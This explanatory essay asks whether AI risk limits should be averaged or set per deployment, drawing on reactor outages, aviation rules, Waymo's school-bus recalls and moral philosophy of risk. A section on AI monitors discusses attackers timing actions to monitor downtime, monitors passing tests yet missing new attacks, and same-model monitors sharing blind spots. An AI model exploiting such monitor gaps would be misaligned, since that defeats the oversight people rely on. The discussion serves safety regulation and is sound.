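The yearly total rises from 20 to about 21.5 in a million, still far below the limit of 100. But the outage exceeds the limit on temporary risk by half. To meet that limit, the operator would have to end the outage within about two days or reduce the risk during it, for example by bringing in a temporary generator.

The outage limit would not be enough without the yearly one. Twelve two-day outages would each meet the outage limit, but together they would add about 12 in a million to the year's risk, raising it by more than half. The number of outages matters particularly for a permanent change, because the owner can use the longer outage time repeatedly.

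The limit also has to account for everything else that is out of service. Suppose risk accumulates at 10,000 in a million per year when both generators are unavailable. One hour in that state adds about 1.1 in a million, which exceeds the outage limit even though neither generator has been out for long. A separate time limit for each generator would miss this unless it also restricted overlapping outages.

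Aviation regulators began with a limit on average risk and later added limits on temporary risk. Nuclear plants, by contrast, already had time limits on outages in the mid-1980s, when the NRC began using risk assessments to help decide whether to relax them. According to the NRC's list of guides, *Power Reactors (Division 1)*, the first versions of Guides 1.174 and 1.177 appeared a month apart in 1998. Risk calculations have often helped plant owners get permission for longer outages or less frequent tests. This can improve safety, for instance by reducing workers' exposure to radiation, but it also shows that a numerical limit on temporary risk can be used to loosen an older, simpler rule.

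### Applying temporary limits to AI

AI systems also have temporary states of higher risk, most clearly when a safeguard is disabled. Suppose an AI agent carries out a million tasks a day. One task in a million would do serious harm without a monitor that blocks dangerous actions, but none would while the monitor is working. Each day the monitor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of silently failing, perhaps because of a faulty software update, and the developer tests it every 30 days.

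Just before a test, there is about a 3 percent chance that the monitor is broken, and the mean over the month is 1.5 percent. The average risk per task is therefore

0.015 × 1/1,000,000 = 1.5 in 100 million.

The agent easily meets an average limit of 1 in 10 million. But when the monitor breaks, it stays broken for about 15 days on average, and the agent does serious harm about 15 times. If the developer tests the monitor every day, the chance that it is broken never exceeds about 1 in 1,000, and each breakdown leads to an average of 0.5 cases of serious harm. Frequent checks should also cost far less than in aviation, because the developer can test the monitor at any time by sending it a harmless imitation of a dangerous action.

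The method for reactor outages suits safeguards that a developer switches off deliberately. If the developer turns the monitor off for six hours to repair it, the expected harm is 0.25 cases. Cutting the agent's workload by 90 percent during the repair could reduce that to 0.025. A regulator could limit the length of each repair and the yearly total, and ban developers from disabling certain safeguards at the same time.

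Giving an agent a new tool, such as the ability to make payments, is more like permanently altering a reactor than like an outage, because the agent keeps the tool. The developer would have to show that the lasting increase in risk was small and then monitor the results. A temporary limit could still apply to the first weeks, when little is known about how the agent uses the tool. The developer might cap the size of payments until it had more evidence.

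The numerical limits are much harder to transfer. The valve calculation uses failure rates that engineers can estimate from tests and years of service in similar aircraft. A language model has no comparable rate for harmful answers, because its errors depend on what people ask and how they phrase it. Aircraft designs also change slowly, so evidence from one year usually applies to the next, but a developer may replace a model within weeks or even hours, and the new version may fail in different ways.

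The calculation also assumes that the two failures are independent. A valve is no more likely to fail because its backup has jammed, but an attacker who can tell when a monitor is down can wait until then to act. In the example, the monitor is broken 1.5 percent of the time. If attackers act only during those periods, the monitor stops none of their attempts, and an estimate of the risk that assumes random timing is too low by a factor of about 67.

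Inspections of AI monitors may also be less reliable. A mechanic can usually tell whether a valve works, but a monitor may pass its test and still miss a new kind of attack. If each daily test had only a 1 in 10 chance of revealing a broken monitor, the probability that the monitor was broken would eventually reach about 1 in 100, ten times the latency limit.

Aviation regulators, too, rely on failure rates for only some risks. The FAA considers it infeasible to put probabilities on mistakes by crews and mechanics, and it accepts that nobody can test every state of a complex, integrated system. For such systems, manufacturers can use development assurance, a disciplined process of defining what the system must do, checking that those requirements are complete and verifying that the design meets them. This process is difficult to apply to a language model, because developers train its behaviour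 rather than specify it line by line.

A regulator could apply the rule against catastrophic single failures to AI now, because the rule doesn't require estimating a failure rate. A developer would assume that a safeguard had failed and check whether one further error by the model could cause a disaster. If it could, the developer would have to add another safeguard or remove the model's access to whatever made the disaster possible. The FAA counts several failures as one if the manufacturer cannot show that they are independent. By that definition, a monitor built from the same model as the agent it supervises might not count as a backup, since one blind spot could make both fail.

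## Self-driving cars with a good overall record and a specific defect

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has a far lower crash rate than human drivers, but its cars have repeatedly driven past school buses that were picking up or dropping off children. Its overall record would meet most standards that compare average safety with that of human drivers. The violations still led to a federal investigation and a recall, because US regulators look at each dangerous behaviour separately. In this section, a deployment means one situation on the road, such as an encounter with a stopped school bus.

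### The overall record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with those that average human drivers would have over the same distance in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
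| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The first row amounts to about three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. The figures include every such crash involving a Waymo, whoever caused it.

The human benchmark covers passenger vehicles on surface streets and comes from police crash records and mileage estimates for the same counties. Waymo weights the benchmark toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since dense districts usually have more crashes. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes, because about 32 percent of them are not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74 percent lower.

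The benchmark does not adjust for the time of day, and it includes drunk and distracted drivers. A careful, sober driver who switches to Waymo would therefore probably gain less than the table suggests. Waymo would also like to compare its cars with unimpaired drivers, but nobody records how many miles those drivers travel.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo's driverless cars and human drivers in the same places. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) used reports of crashes from 2021 to 2024 and counted only those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Their crash rate was 68 percent lower than the human rate, and their rate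 of injury crashes was 81 percent lower. The overall crash rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix and 35 percent lower in San Francisco, but 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

The IIHS researchers still depended on Waymo for mileage data, which companies do not have to disclose. They also had to classify the crashes by hand, which they consider unsustainable as fleets grow.

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) examines 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind. Waymo's own mistakes mostly involved stopping in the wrong place, in one case on a freeway just past an entrance ramp.

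### What the record can say about deaths

Waymo has not driven far enough to show whether its cars reduce deaths. Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (2026) counts three fatal collisions involving Waymo cars, none considered Waymo's fault. The third happened in Dallas in August 2026, when a car hit a man and threw him into a Waymo (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026). The other two happened in the 271 million miles driven through the end of June.

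American drivers cover about 80 million miles per death, so at that rate 271 million miles would result in about 3.4 deaths. Waymo's two is fewer, but a fleet exactly as deadly as the average would have about a one-in-three chance of two or fewer. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reports that a Berkeley researcher did the same calculation a few months earlier, when Waymo had driven 127 million miles with the same two fatal crashes, and found that Waymo did worse than the average driver.

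The comparison is crude because the national rate includes freeways. It is also somewhat unfair to Waymo, because a death in a collision between two ordinary cars is spread over the miles of both cars in the national rate, while a death in a collision with a Waymo is counted in full against Waymo's miles alone.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, estimates that a clear comparison would take about 2 billion miles. Waymo drove about 100 million in the first half of 2026. At that pace it would need more than eight years, although its fleet is growing. Koopman also told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after major software updates, since a new version may be more dangerous than the versions that built the record. One such update contributed to the school bus violations.

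### The school bus violations

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On September 22, 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around it. According to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the car passed close to students getting off on one side of the bus, then drove past the stop arm on the other. The agency, which regulates vehicle safety, learned of the incident from a news report and opened an investigation on October 17. Waymo's cars were driving about 2 million miles a week at the time, so the agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

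Atlanta's school district reported six cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses between May and mid-November, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). Austin's district had recorded 19 since the start of the school year. In one Austin case, NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports, a Waymo drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Waymo refused the Austin district's request to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon, hours given in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025).

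The company explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed on December 10. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated August 20 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus could wrongly classify itself as being in the bus's way, and drive on. (The Atlanta cases go back to May, so this fault may not explain all of them.)

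Waymo's engineers identified the problem in October, and the company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between November 5 and 17. On December 2, its Safety Board considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally and still decided on a recall. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

Austin's school district reported five more violations in November, after Waymo had said it updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Some of the cars involved may not yet have received the update. The district had counted 23 violations by late January, and Education Week (2026) reports that they continued after the December recall.

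At least one of the later cases had a different cause. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on a four-lane street. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo did. The National Transportation Safety Board describes the incident in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

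On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall has fixed the defect. It covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The agency's stated reason, quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026), is that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy.

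### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

In January, Waymo said it was "confident that our safety performance around school buses is superior to human drivers" (Republic World, *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses*, 2026). It added that its cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters every week. In response to the recall query, it said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

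The comparison may well be correct, since many human drivers pass school buses, as five did on January 12. But neither statement gives a rate for Waymo or for human drivers. Dividing Waymo's known violations by its thousands of weekly encounters would understate its rate, because two school districts reported most of the violations, while the encounters are nationwide.

A period without citations is also weaker evidence than a period without violations, because a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it and the police act on it. Schools are also closed for much of the summer, which leaves fewer opportunities for violations. Even so, about eight months without a citation is a marked improvement on autumn 2025, when Waymo's cars received 12 in about seven weeks.

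### The legal test for a safety defect

NHTSA does not approve vehicles before they go on the road. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, and the agency can act later if a vehicle breaks those standards or has "a defect posing an unreasonable risk to safety". According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024), the federal standards mainly cover the features of conventional cars, so a driverless car's behaviour in traffic usually falls under the defect test. NHTSA looks for a specific behaviour, design fault or other problem that it can link to a pattern of harmful events. Historically, it has not considered whether the vehicle as a whole reduces risk.

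A low crash rate does not rule out a defect. Crash counts leave out near misses, even when a car almost hits a child. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) points out that the IIHS study covers only collisions, so it leaves out the dangers of passing school buses and blocking emergency vehicles. Even if a rare failure did cause harm, it would barely change the total. If one of the school bus violations had seriously injured a child, Waymo's reduction in serious crashes would have fallen from 95 percent to 93 percent.

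The defect test still falls short of a full per-deployment standard, because NHTSA groups situations by behaviour and judges the risk of the group. Safe encounters with school buses can therefore partly offset dangerous ones, but safe miles on empty streets cannot. The result depends on how broadly the agency defines the behaviour. If the defect is that software makes a car drive on when it wrongly classifies itself as blocking a bus, the November update may have fixed it. If the defect is defined more broadly, as Waymo's cars passing stopped school buses, the update did not fix it, because the remote assistant's mistake on January 12 produced the same dangerous behaviour.

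Waymo has since recalled its cars over other unusual conditions. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo failed to stop at an impassable flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The company tightened its restrictions on driving in bad weather the same day, then recalled 3,791 vehicles, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). In June it issued another recall because its cars could drive at speed into closed construction zones on freeways. NHTSA reports that Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on a fix. The headline comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways, so it would not have revealed this fault even if the cars had crashed.

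### Positive risk balance

Self-driving car companies often defend their cars' safety with a different test, positive risk balance, which a car passes if it is safer than a human driver. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) cite a 2017 German government ethics commission for the term and explain that people usually apply the test to deaths, comparing the car's death rate with that of similar human-driven vehicles. The standard applies on average, and its limit is the human rate. Waymo passes easily if the test counts injuries, but cannot yet show that it passes if the test counts only deaths.

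The car industry's main safety standard for electronic systems, ISO 26262, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. In practice, manufacturers list the hazards and reduce the risk from each until it is no longer unreasonable. Koopman and Widen note that this standard does not explicitly require anyone to calculate the vehicle's total risk, so small risks can add up, as they can under a per-deployment limit. A newer standard for autonomous vehicles, UL 4600, covers overall risk and strongly recommends adding up the individual risks.

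Waymo considers both its record over time and the safety of each release. It publicises its crash rates but acknowledges that they are not meant to establish whether its cars are safe enough. For that, it relies on a safety case, in which it has to show an absence of unreasonable risk before it releases a new version.

Koopman and Widen argue that beating human drivers on average is not enough. A car could reduce total harm while shifting some of the risk onto vulnerable people. For example, a fleet that prevented 100 injuries to people in cars but caused 10 more injuries to pedestrians would reduce total injuries by 90 while leaving pedestrians worse off.

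Waymo's figures show no such shift for pedestrians as a group, who are in 93 percent fewer injury crashes than the benchmark predicts, but the figures do not separate out children at bus stops. Koopman and Widen's own example is the Tenderloin, a disadvantaged district of San Francisco. The fire department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with its work, and 11 were in or near this small area. The Tenderloin is one of the busiest places in the country for emergency calls, so the number may be partly due to fire crews going there more often.

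Koopman and Widen are also concerned about negligence, and think a definition of safety for automated vehicles should include legal and ethical constraints as well as risk. A person who illegally passes a school bus can get a ticket even after 30 years without a crash, because the law judges what the driver did on that occasion. They also mention a driving system that was recalled because its manufacturer had programmed it to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. Many people drive this way, and a developer might be able to show that it seldom causes a crash, but a developer who programs it has decided in advance that every car will break the law.

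Their third argument is that because NHTSA regulates specific behaviours, a company that aims only for a better average than human drivers can still face a recall over one thing its cars do badly. Some of these behaviours hardly appear in crash statistics. For example, a robotaxi that stops because it cannot handle a situation may avoid a collision but delay an ambulance.

Judging each behaviour separately has a weakness too, because fixing one can make another worse. Waymo's school bus fault came from a feature meant to keep its cars from blocking buses. If engineers now make the cars wait longer whenever a situation is unclear, they may cause more rear-end collisions, and a regulator who looked only at school buses would miss this. The overall crash rate is a good way to check whether a repair has made the cars more dangerous in other ways, provided the harm shows up as crashes.

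### The cost of delay

Defenders of positive risk balance reply that people die while regulators wait for a better car. In *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the head of GHSA, an association of state highway safety offices, complains that people expect autonomous vehicles to be flawless while "quietly accepting" the record of human drivers. Waymo cites a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that releasing cars slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

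Based on Waymo's figures, its cars drove about 17 million miles a month in the first half of 2026, and average human drivers would have had about 52 more injury crashes a month over the same distance, including three or four with serious injuries or deaths.

Koopman and Wagner object that the RAND study assumed developers know exactly how safe a car is when they release it. Developers have to estimate this, and a car they expect to be safer than human drivers may turn out to be less safe. Koopman and Wagner consider it impractical to demand proof before release. They would accept a reasonable expectation of safety if the developer has tested as much as it practicably can, follows sound engineering methods and investigates near misses without waiting for people to get hurt. By that standard, the school bus violations required a prompt response even though nobody was injured.

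The benefit also depends on how people would travel without Waymo. Zipper warns that robotaxis may increase total driving. But Waymo has 82 percent fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, so injury crashes would rise only if each human-driven mile it replaced led to more than five Waymo miles. The case is weaker for passengers who would otherwise take a bus or train. Streetsblog cites an estimate that drivers die at ten times the rate of transit riders.

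The argument from delay is a good reason against taking the whole fleet off the road, but a much weaker one against fixing a single fault. The December recall took no cars out of service, because Waymo had already updated them all. To address the problems with floods and construction zones, Waymo restricted its cars in the dangerous conditions and let them keep driving elsewhere.

Austin's request would have had a larger downside. Suppose Waymo drives a million miles a month there, a third of them during the hours when the school district wanted its cars off the road. If average human drivers took over those miles, there would be about one more injury crash a month, by Waymo's figures. Waymo and the district had no published estimate of the risk to children to weigh against that. Keeping the cars off only the streets with bus stops during those hours might have removed much of the risk to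 children with a fraction of the extra crashes.

Such restrictions work best when the company knows in advance where the danger will be. A school bus can stop on almost any street, so the car also has to recognise a stopped bus when it reaches one. On January 12 the Waymo stopped correctly but relied on a remote assistant to tell it whether the bus's signals were on.

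## Whether an average can justify a risk to the people exposed to it

Even when an average is accurate, some people can have a fair complaint. A robotaxi fleet might prevent many injuries overall but increase the risk to a child at a bus stop. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether benefits to some people can justify a risk to others. In this section, a deployment means the use of an AI system for one person over one year, so an average over deployments is also an average over people. Where philosophers discuss single acts, a deployment means one act.

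### Where safety effort prevents the most harm

Suppose a region lets an AI system decide where its ambulances wait. The region has 900,000 people in a city and 100,000 in outlying villages. At present, each person has a 10 in 100,000 chance each year of dying because an ambulance comes too late. The developer can set the system to minimise deaths, or to minimise them without raising anyone's risk.

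| Dispatch system | City risk per 100,000 | Village risk per 100,000 | Average per 100,000 | Deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present system | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| AI, fewest deaths | 4 | 20 | 5.6 | 56 |
| AI, nobody worse off | 6 | 10 | 6.4 | 64 |

The case for an averaged standard is that a regulator who chooses the "nobody worse off" setting to protect the villagers has to accept eight more deaths a year than under the "fewest deaths" setting. An ambulance in the city is close to more people, so moving ambulances there prevents 18 city deaths a year and causes 10 in the villages.

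A limit of 6 in 100,000 on the average risk would allow the setting that doubles the villagers' risk and rule out the one that makes nobody worse off. A limit of 10 in 100,000 on each person's risk would rule out the first setting and allow the second, but it would also allow the present system, under which 100 people die.

The encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* objects that expected-utility reasoning treats people only as carriers of benefits and harms, and makes no moral distinction between taking a risk for one's own gain and exposing someone else to the same risk for that gain. *So severe and close restraint* describes a related complaint from critics of cost-benefit analysis, who say that a policy should be justifiable to everyone it affects and that a favourable total doesn't show that it is.

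Defenders of averages reply that almost everything people do puts someone at risk. Wherever ambulances are stationed, for example, somebody will be far from one. Fried, in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that principles that truly avoid adding up harms and benefits across people would rule out all action if they applied to ordinary risky conduct. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* says this objection appears fatal to a right against risk, unless someone can say how large a risk must be before the right applies.

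### Gains that everyone can expect beforehand

Contractualism can permit some risks without adding up benefits. In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is right if people can justify it to each other on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. Each person's complaint is considered separately, so a million small complaints do not add up to a large one.

Contractualists disagree about whether to judge complaints before or after people know who is harmed. Suppose an AI system schedules operations for a million patients. It spares each three weeks of pain but gives each an independent one-in-a-million chance of dying from a scheduling error. On average, one patient dies. If we judge complaints afterwards (ex post), that patient's is far stronger than that of anyone who would have waited in pain, so the hospital should not use the system. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*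 (2012) points out that this approach makes most public policy hard to justify.

Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends judging complaints beforehand (ex ante). The hospital compares what each patient can expect from each policy and chooses the one that satisfies the strongest individual claim, without adding claims together across patients. Almost any patient would accept a one-in-a-million risk to avoid three weeks of pain, so the hospital may use the system.

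Adding up the patients' expected gains would have given the same answer. If each of a million patients expects the same net gain, the total is a million times that gain, so it is positive whenever each patient's gain is. Fried suspects that many contractualist principles are aggregation under another name, and the two methods do agree when risks are equal.

When risks are unequal, a system can meet an averaged limit and still be hard to justify to some of the people exposed. Suppose a hospital uses a system on a million patients, and the whole danger falls on 1,000 with a rare blood disorder, who each face a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. The expected number of deaths is one and the average risk is one in a million, just as if all the patients faced the same risk, so an averaged limit treats the two cases alike. But many of the 1,000 would rather wait three weeks in pain than take that risk.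 If the danger fell entirely on one known patient, who was certain to die, the hospital could not justify the system to that patient.

Like a per-deployment limit, the ex ante argument can therefore favour a hospital that skips the blood test, since without the test everyone appears to gain. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney finds it extremely implausible that someone could be allowed to kill a few innocent people to save many only if they avoid finding out who those few are. The ex ante argument should count only for risks that remain hidden after a reasonable search.

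People can also expect to gain from a policy without having agreed to it. A villager cannot opt out of the region's ambulance system the way a patient can refuse an operation.

If followed strictly, Frick's approach would protect the villagers. Compared with the "nobody worse off" setting, the "fewest deaths" setting lowers each city resident's risk of death by 2 in 100,000 and raises each villager's by 10 in 100,000, so each villager has the stronger claim. Protecting the villagers means eight more deaths a year overall, and the toll could be much higher. If only 100 people lived in the villages, each would have just as strong a claim. Protecting them would save about one life a century, while about 18 more city residents would die every year.

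*Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"* (John 2014) examines this conflict between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk. John thinks ex ante contractualism matches our intuitions in many such cases, but doubts it can match all of them. Suikkanen proposes a compromise that counts both the harms people actually suffer and the risks they have to live with.

### What could answer the villagers' complaint

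The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but that others may override this right if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Road traffic could be such a system if drivers put each other at risk about equally and all gain from being able to drive.

The "fewest deaths" setting fails Hansson's test because it doubles the villagers' risk and gives them nothing in return. The "nobody worse off" setting adds no risk for them to object to, though they might still ask for a share of the benefit.

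The region could instead keep the "fewest deaths" setting and pay for heart checks that cut each villager's yearly chance of dying by 12 in 100,000. Together, the setting and the checks would lower each villager's yearly chance of dying by 2 in 100,000, so the region could defend the package to every one of them.

It is unclear which benefits such a package can include. Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, criticizes Hansson for not explaining what makes a risk part of a fair system. If the heart checks count, the region might also count a new village library, or roads it built 20 years ago. A regulator who accepted any benefit from any source could excuse almost any risk, so a benefit should count only if the villagers would not get it without accepting the risk.

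Another possible answer is for the city to compensate the villagers. Suppose each villager would accept $1,000 a year for the extra risk of 10 in 100,000, or $100 million in total. At the same rate, the extra safety is worth $200 a year to each city resident, or $180 million in total. The city could pay the villagers and still be $80 million better off. But an averaged standard does not require the city to pay, and without payment the villagers bear the extra risk uncompensated.

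People can receive compensation in advance for bearing a risk, or after an accident for the harm they suffered. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualism cannot explain why victims should receive compensation after an accident. If the hospital justified the risk to every patient beforehand, it is hard to see what complaint an injured patient still has. A partial answer is that most patients would prefer, in advance, a policy that promised to compensate anyone who was harmed.

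### Two permitted risks that are forbidden together

Someone who sides with the villagers may want to limit the risk of every act. Suppose no act may have more than a 1 percent chance of killing an innocent person, however much good it would do. Two acts that each have an independent 0.9 percent chance are both within the limit. Together, their chance of killing at least one innocent person is

1 − 0.991² ≈ 1.8 percent.

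A single act with that risk would break the limit.

Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, used this problem to attack moral absolutism, the view that some kinds of act are wrong whatever their consequences. In their example, which Tarsney retells, two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill a different group of ten people. A marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier who endangers it. The marksman may kill a deliberate attacker but not someone unaware of the danger, and cannot tell whether either skier is acting deliberately. If the chance that each skier is innocent is just under the limit on acceptable risk, the marksman may shoot either one, but the risk of killing an innocent person exceeds the limit if the marksman shoots both.

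Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, explains why an absolutist cannot easily avoid having such a limit. A limit of zero would forbid almost everything, since almost any act has some chance of killing an innocent person. A rule that applied only when the death was certain would almost never apply. But any limit in between conflicts with a principle that Huemer calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". If it is right to do A whether or not one does B, and right to do B whether or not one does A, then it is right to do both. (The "whether or not" excludes acts that interfere with each other, such as cutting two wires on a bomb when cutting either one alone would defuse it.)

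A regulator may treat 1 percent as a convenient rule and be willing to raise it for a large enough benefit. Such a regulator can admit that the total risk matters too. The problem is more serious if no benefit can justify exceeding the limit, which is how some people think about the risk of a catastrophe.

#### Limiting the whole series

An absolutist could apply the limit to a series of acts as well as to each act. Huemer tests this idea on criminal trials. Suppose courts convict only when the chance of innocence is a thousandth of the 1 percent limit, or 1 in 100,000. After a million such convictions, we should expect about ten of the people convicted to be innocent, and the chance that none are is about 1 in 22,000. A 1 percent limit on the whole series would therefore forbid even this very cautious system.

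Huemer also asks whose acts belong to the series. If it includes everyone's acts, each conviction raises the standard of proof for the next jury. If it includes only the jury's own acts, a jury that has already convicted someone with a 4 percent chance of innocence might need 99 percent certainty in its next case, while a new jury needs only 95 percent. Tarsney likewise finds it implausible that one person may take a risk that another may not, simply because the second has used up more of a lifetime "moral risk budget".

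This objection is weaker against a regulator than against a jury. A verdict should not depend on which cases the jurors heard before, but a regulator can openly divide a risk budget among AI developers in advance. The budget still has the other problem Huemer raises, because a fixed total is harder to meet as useful activity grows.

#### Limiting the risk to each person

Another option is to limit the risk to any one person. The marksman could then shoot both skiers, because neither has more than the permitted chance of being killed while innocent. The limit would still forbid some pairs of individually permitted acts that threaten the same person, but Huemer has a more serious counterexample. In it, the limit is a 10 percent chance of killing any particular innocent person, and a soldier can end a just war in three ways, each of which would save many more lives than it would take.

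| Tactic | Expected innocent deaths | Highest risk to one innocent person | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot the enemy leader's brother, who may be innocent | 0.101 | 10.1% | Forbidden |
| Bomb a building with 500 people, who are either all innocent or all combatants | 50 | 10% | Permitted |
| Destroy one of ten cities, chosen at random, each with a million innocent people | 1,000,000 | 10% | Permitted |

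The limit forbids the least harmful tactic and permits one that is certain to kill a million people. A regulator can avoid this result by also limiting the total risk. US rules for rocket launches, for example, set separate limits on the risk to the public as a whole and to the most exposed person.

#### Judging each choice alone

In *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch reply to Jackson and Smith by judging each decision separately. Tarsney defends a similar view, on which the marksman makes two choices. Each shot is acceptable because it is within the limit, so shooting both skiers is acceptable too.

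Jackson and Smith ask what happens if the marksman can hit both skiers with one bullet. Tarsney answers that there are still two choices if the marksman could have shot either skier alone. If the marksman can only shoot both or neither, there is one choice, and its risk exceeds the limit. The verdicts differ even though the same people would live and die in each case, which Tarsney accepts as a drawback of the view.

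Tarsney shows how serious this problem can be for an absolutist by imagining an agent who takes a thousand risks. Each has a 1 percent chance of killing an innocent person and is certain to save ten others, so on average ten people die and 10,000 are saved. If the agent may take each risk separately, it seems arbitrary to forbid pressing a single button that takes them all at once. If the agent may press that button, it is hard to justify forbidding a similar button that is certain to kill exactly ten. An absolutist must reject one of these steps, and Tarsney thinks the least implausible one to reject is the first, from a thousand separate choices to one choice with the same effects.

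That distinction would be hard to defend for AI. A developer could update 1,000 hospitals with one command or ask each hospital to approve the update separately, and the patients would face the same risks either way.

Tarsney also tries to explain where a limit could come from. He rules out an option if another is at least as likely to reach any given level of moral value and more likely to reach at least one. In the simplest cases, this rule forbids an act once it is at least 50 percent likely to be wrong. He concedes that this threshold seems far too lax for a judge who might be punishing an innocent person, and it would be just as lax for a safety regulator.

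#### Changing how harms add up

Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, argue that absolutists can use ordinary expected values even if they hold that saving a life matters more than sparing any number of people a mild headache. Martin Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, explains that this is possible if each further headache counts for less than the one before. If headaches count for 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, no number of them adds up to 2, so a death that counts for 2 is always worse.

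Suppose instead that a death counts for 2 million. A risk of death above one in a million then outweighs any number of headaches, so a limit on risk follows from the values themselves. Now consider two acts that each spare 20 people a headache at a 0.9-in-a-million risk of killing someone. Either act alone is worth doing, because the relief is worth almost 2 and the expected harm is 1.8. But it would be wrong to do both, because relief for 40 people is still worth less than 2 and the expected harm rises to 3.6. This does not violate Huemer's principle, since the second act is no longer right once someone has done the first.

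Smith objects that this scheme values different people's wellbeing differently. The fortieth person's headache counts for almost nothing because 39 other people have already had relief, and that would be hard to justify to the fortieth person.

Lee-Stronach's thesis suggests ignoring possibilities that are improbable enough. For example, an official who puts public safety above convenience might be deciding whether to raise a speed limit. Raising it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 1,000 units of safety, for an expected loss of 1. Keeping it has a 45 percent chance of losing 2 units, for an expected loss of 0.9. On these figures, the official should keep the limit, but should raise it if the 1-in-1,000 possibility is too unlikely to count. Ignoring rare, severe AI failures in this way would be dangerous. However, Lee-Stronach lets the probability cut-off depend on the stakes, so a regulator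 could set it much lower for such failures.

Lee-Stronach also observes that the right way to combine risks depends on what the official wants to protect. An official concerned about particular groups, such as children who are outdoors at weekends, can assess weekday and weekend risks separately, but one concerned that anyone might be hurt at any time has to assess the whole week.

Huemer's own solution is to drop absolute limits and give every moral reason a finite weight. If killing an innocent person has weight W, a probability p of doing so has weight pW, and an act is justified if its benefit exceeds pW. Two such acts are then justified together, because their combined benefit exceeds 2pW. W can be so large that only an extreme benefit would justify a substantial risk. But the total permitted risk grows with the benefits, as it does in the expected-harm argument.

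### When a regulator can rely on an average

An average is easiest to defend when the people exposed to the high-risk uses also benefit from the low-risk ones. Suppose each person uses an AI system 1,000 times a year, and the risk of serious harm varies at random from zero to 2 in a billion per use. Almost everyone's total risk for the year is then within 6 percent of one in a million, so hardly anyone is much worse off than anyone else.

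Risks do not even out if the risky uses keep falling on the same people, for example because a speech system mishears their accent. Their yearly risk could be nearly double the average. A regulator should therefore calculate the yearly risk for each group it can identify and compare it with the risk that group would face without the system. The regulator can then use the average to choose among the options that leave no group worse off.

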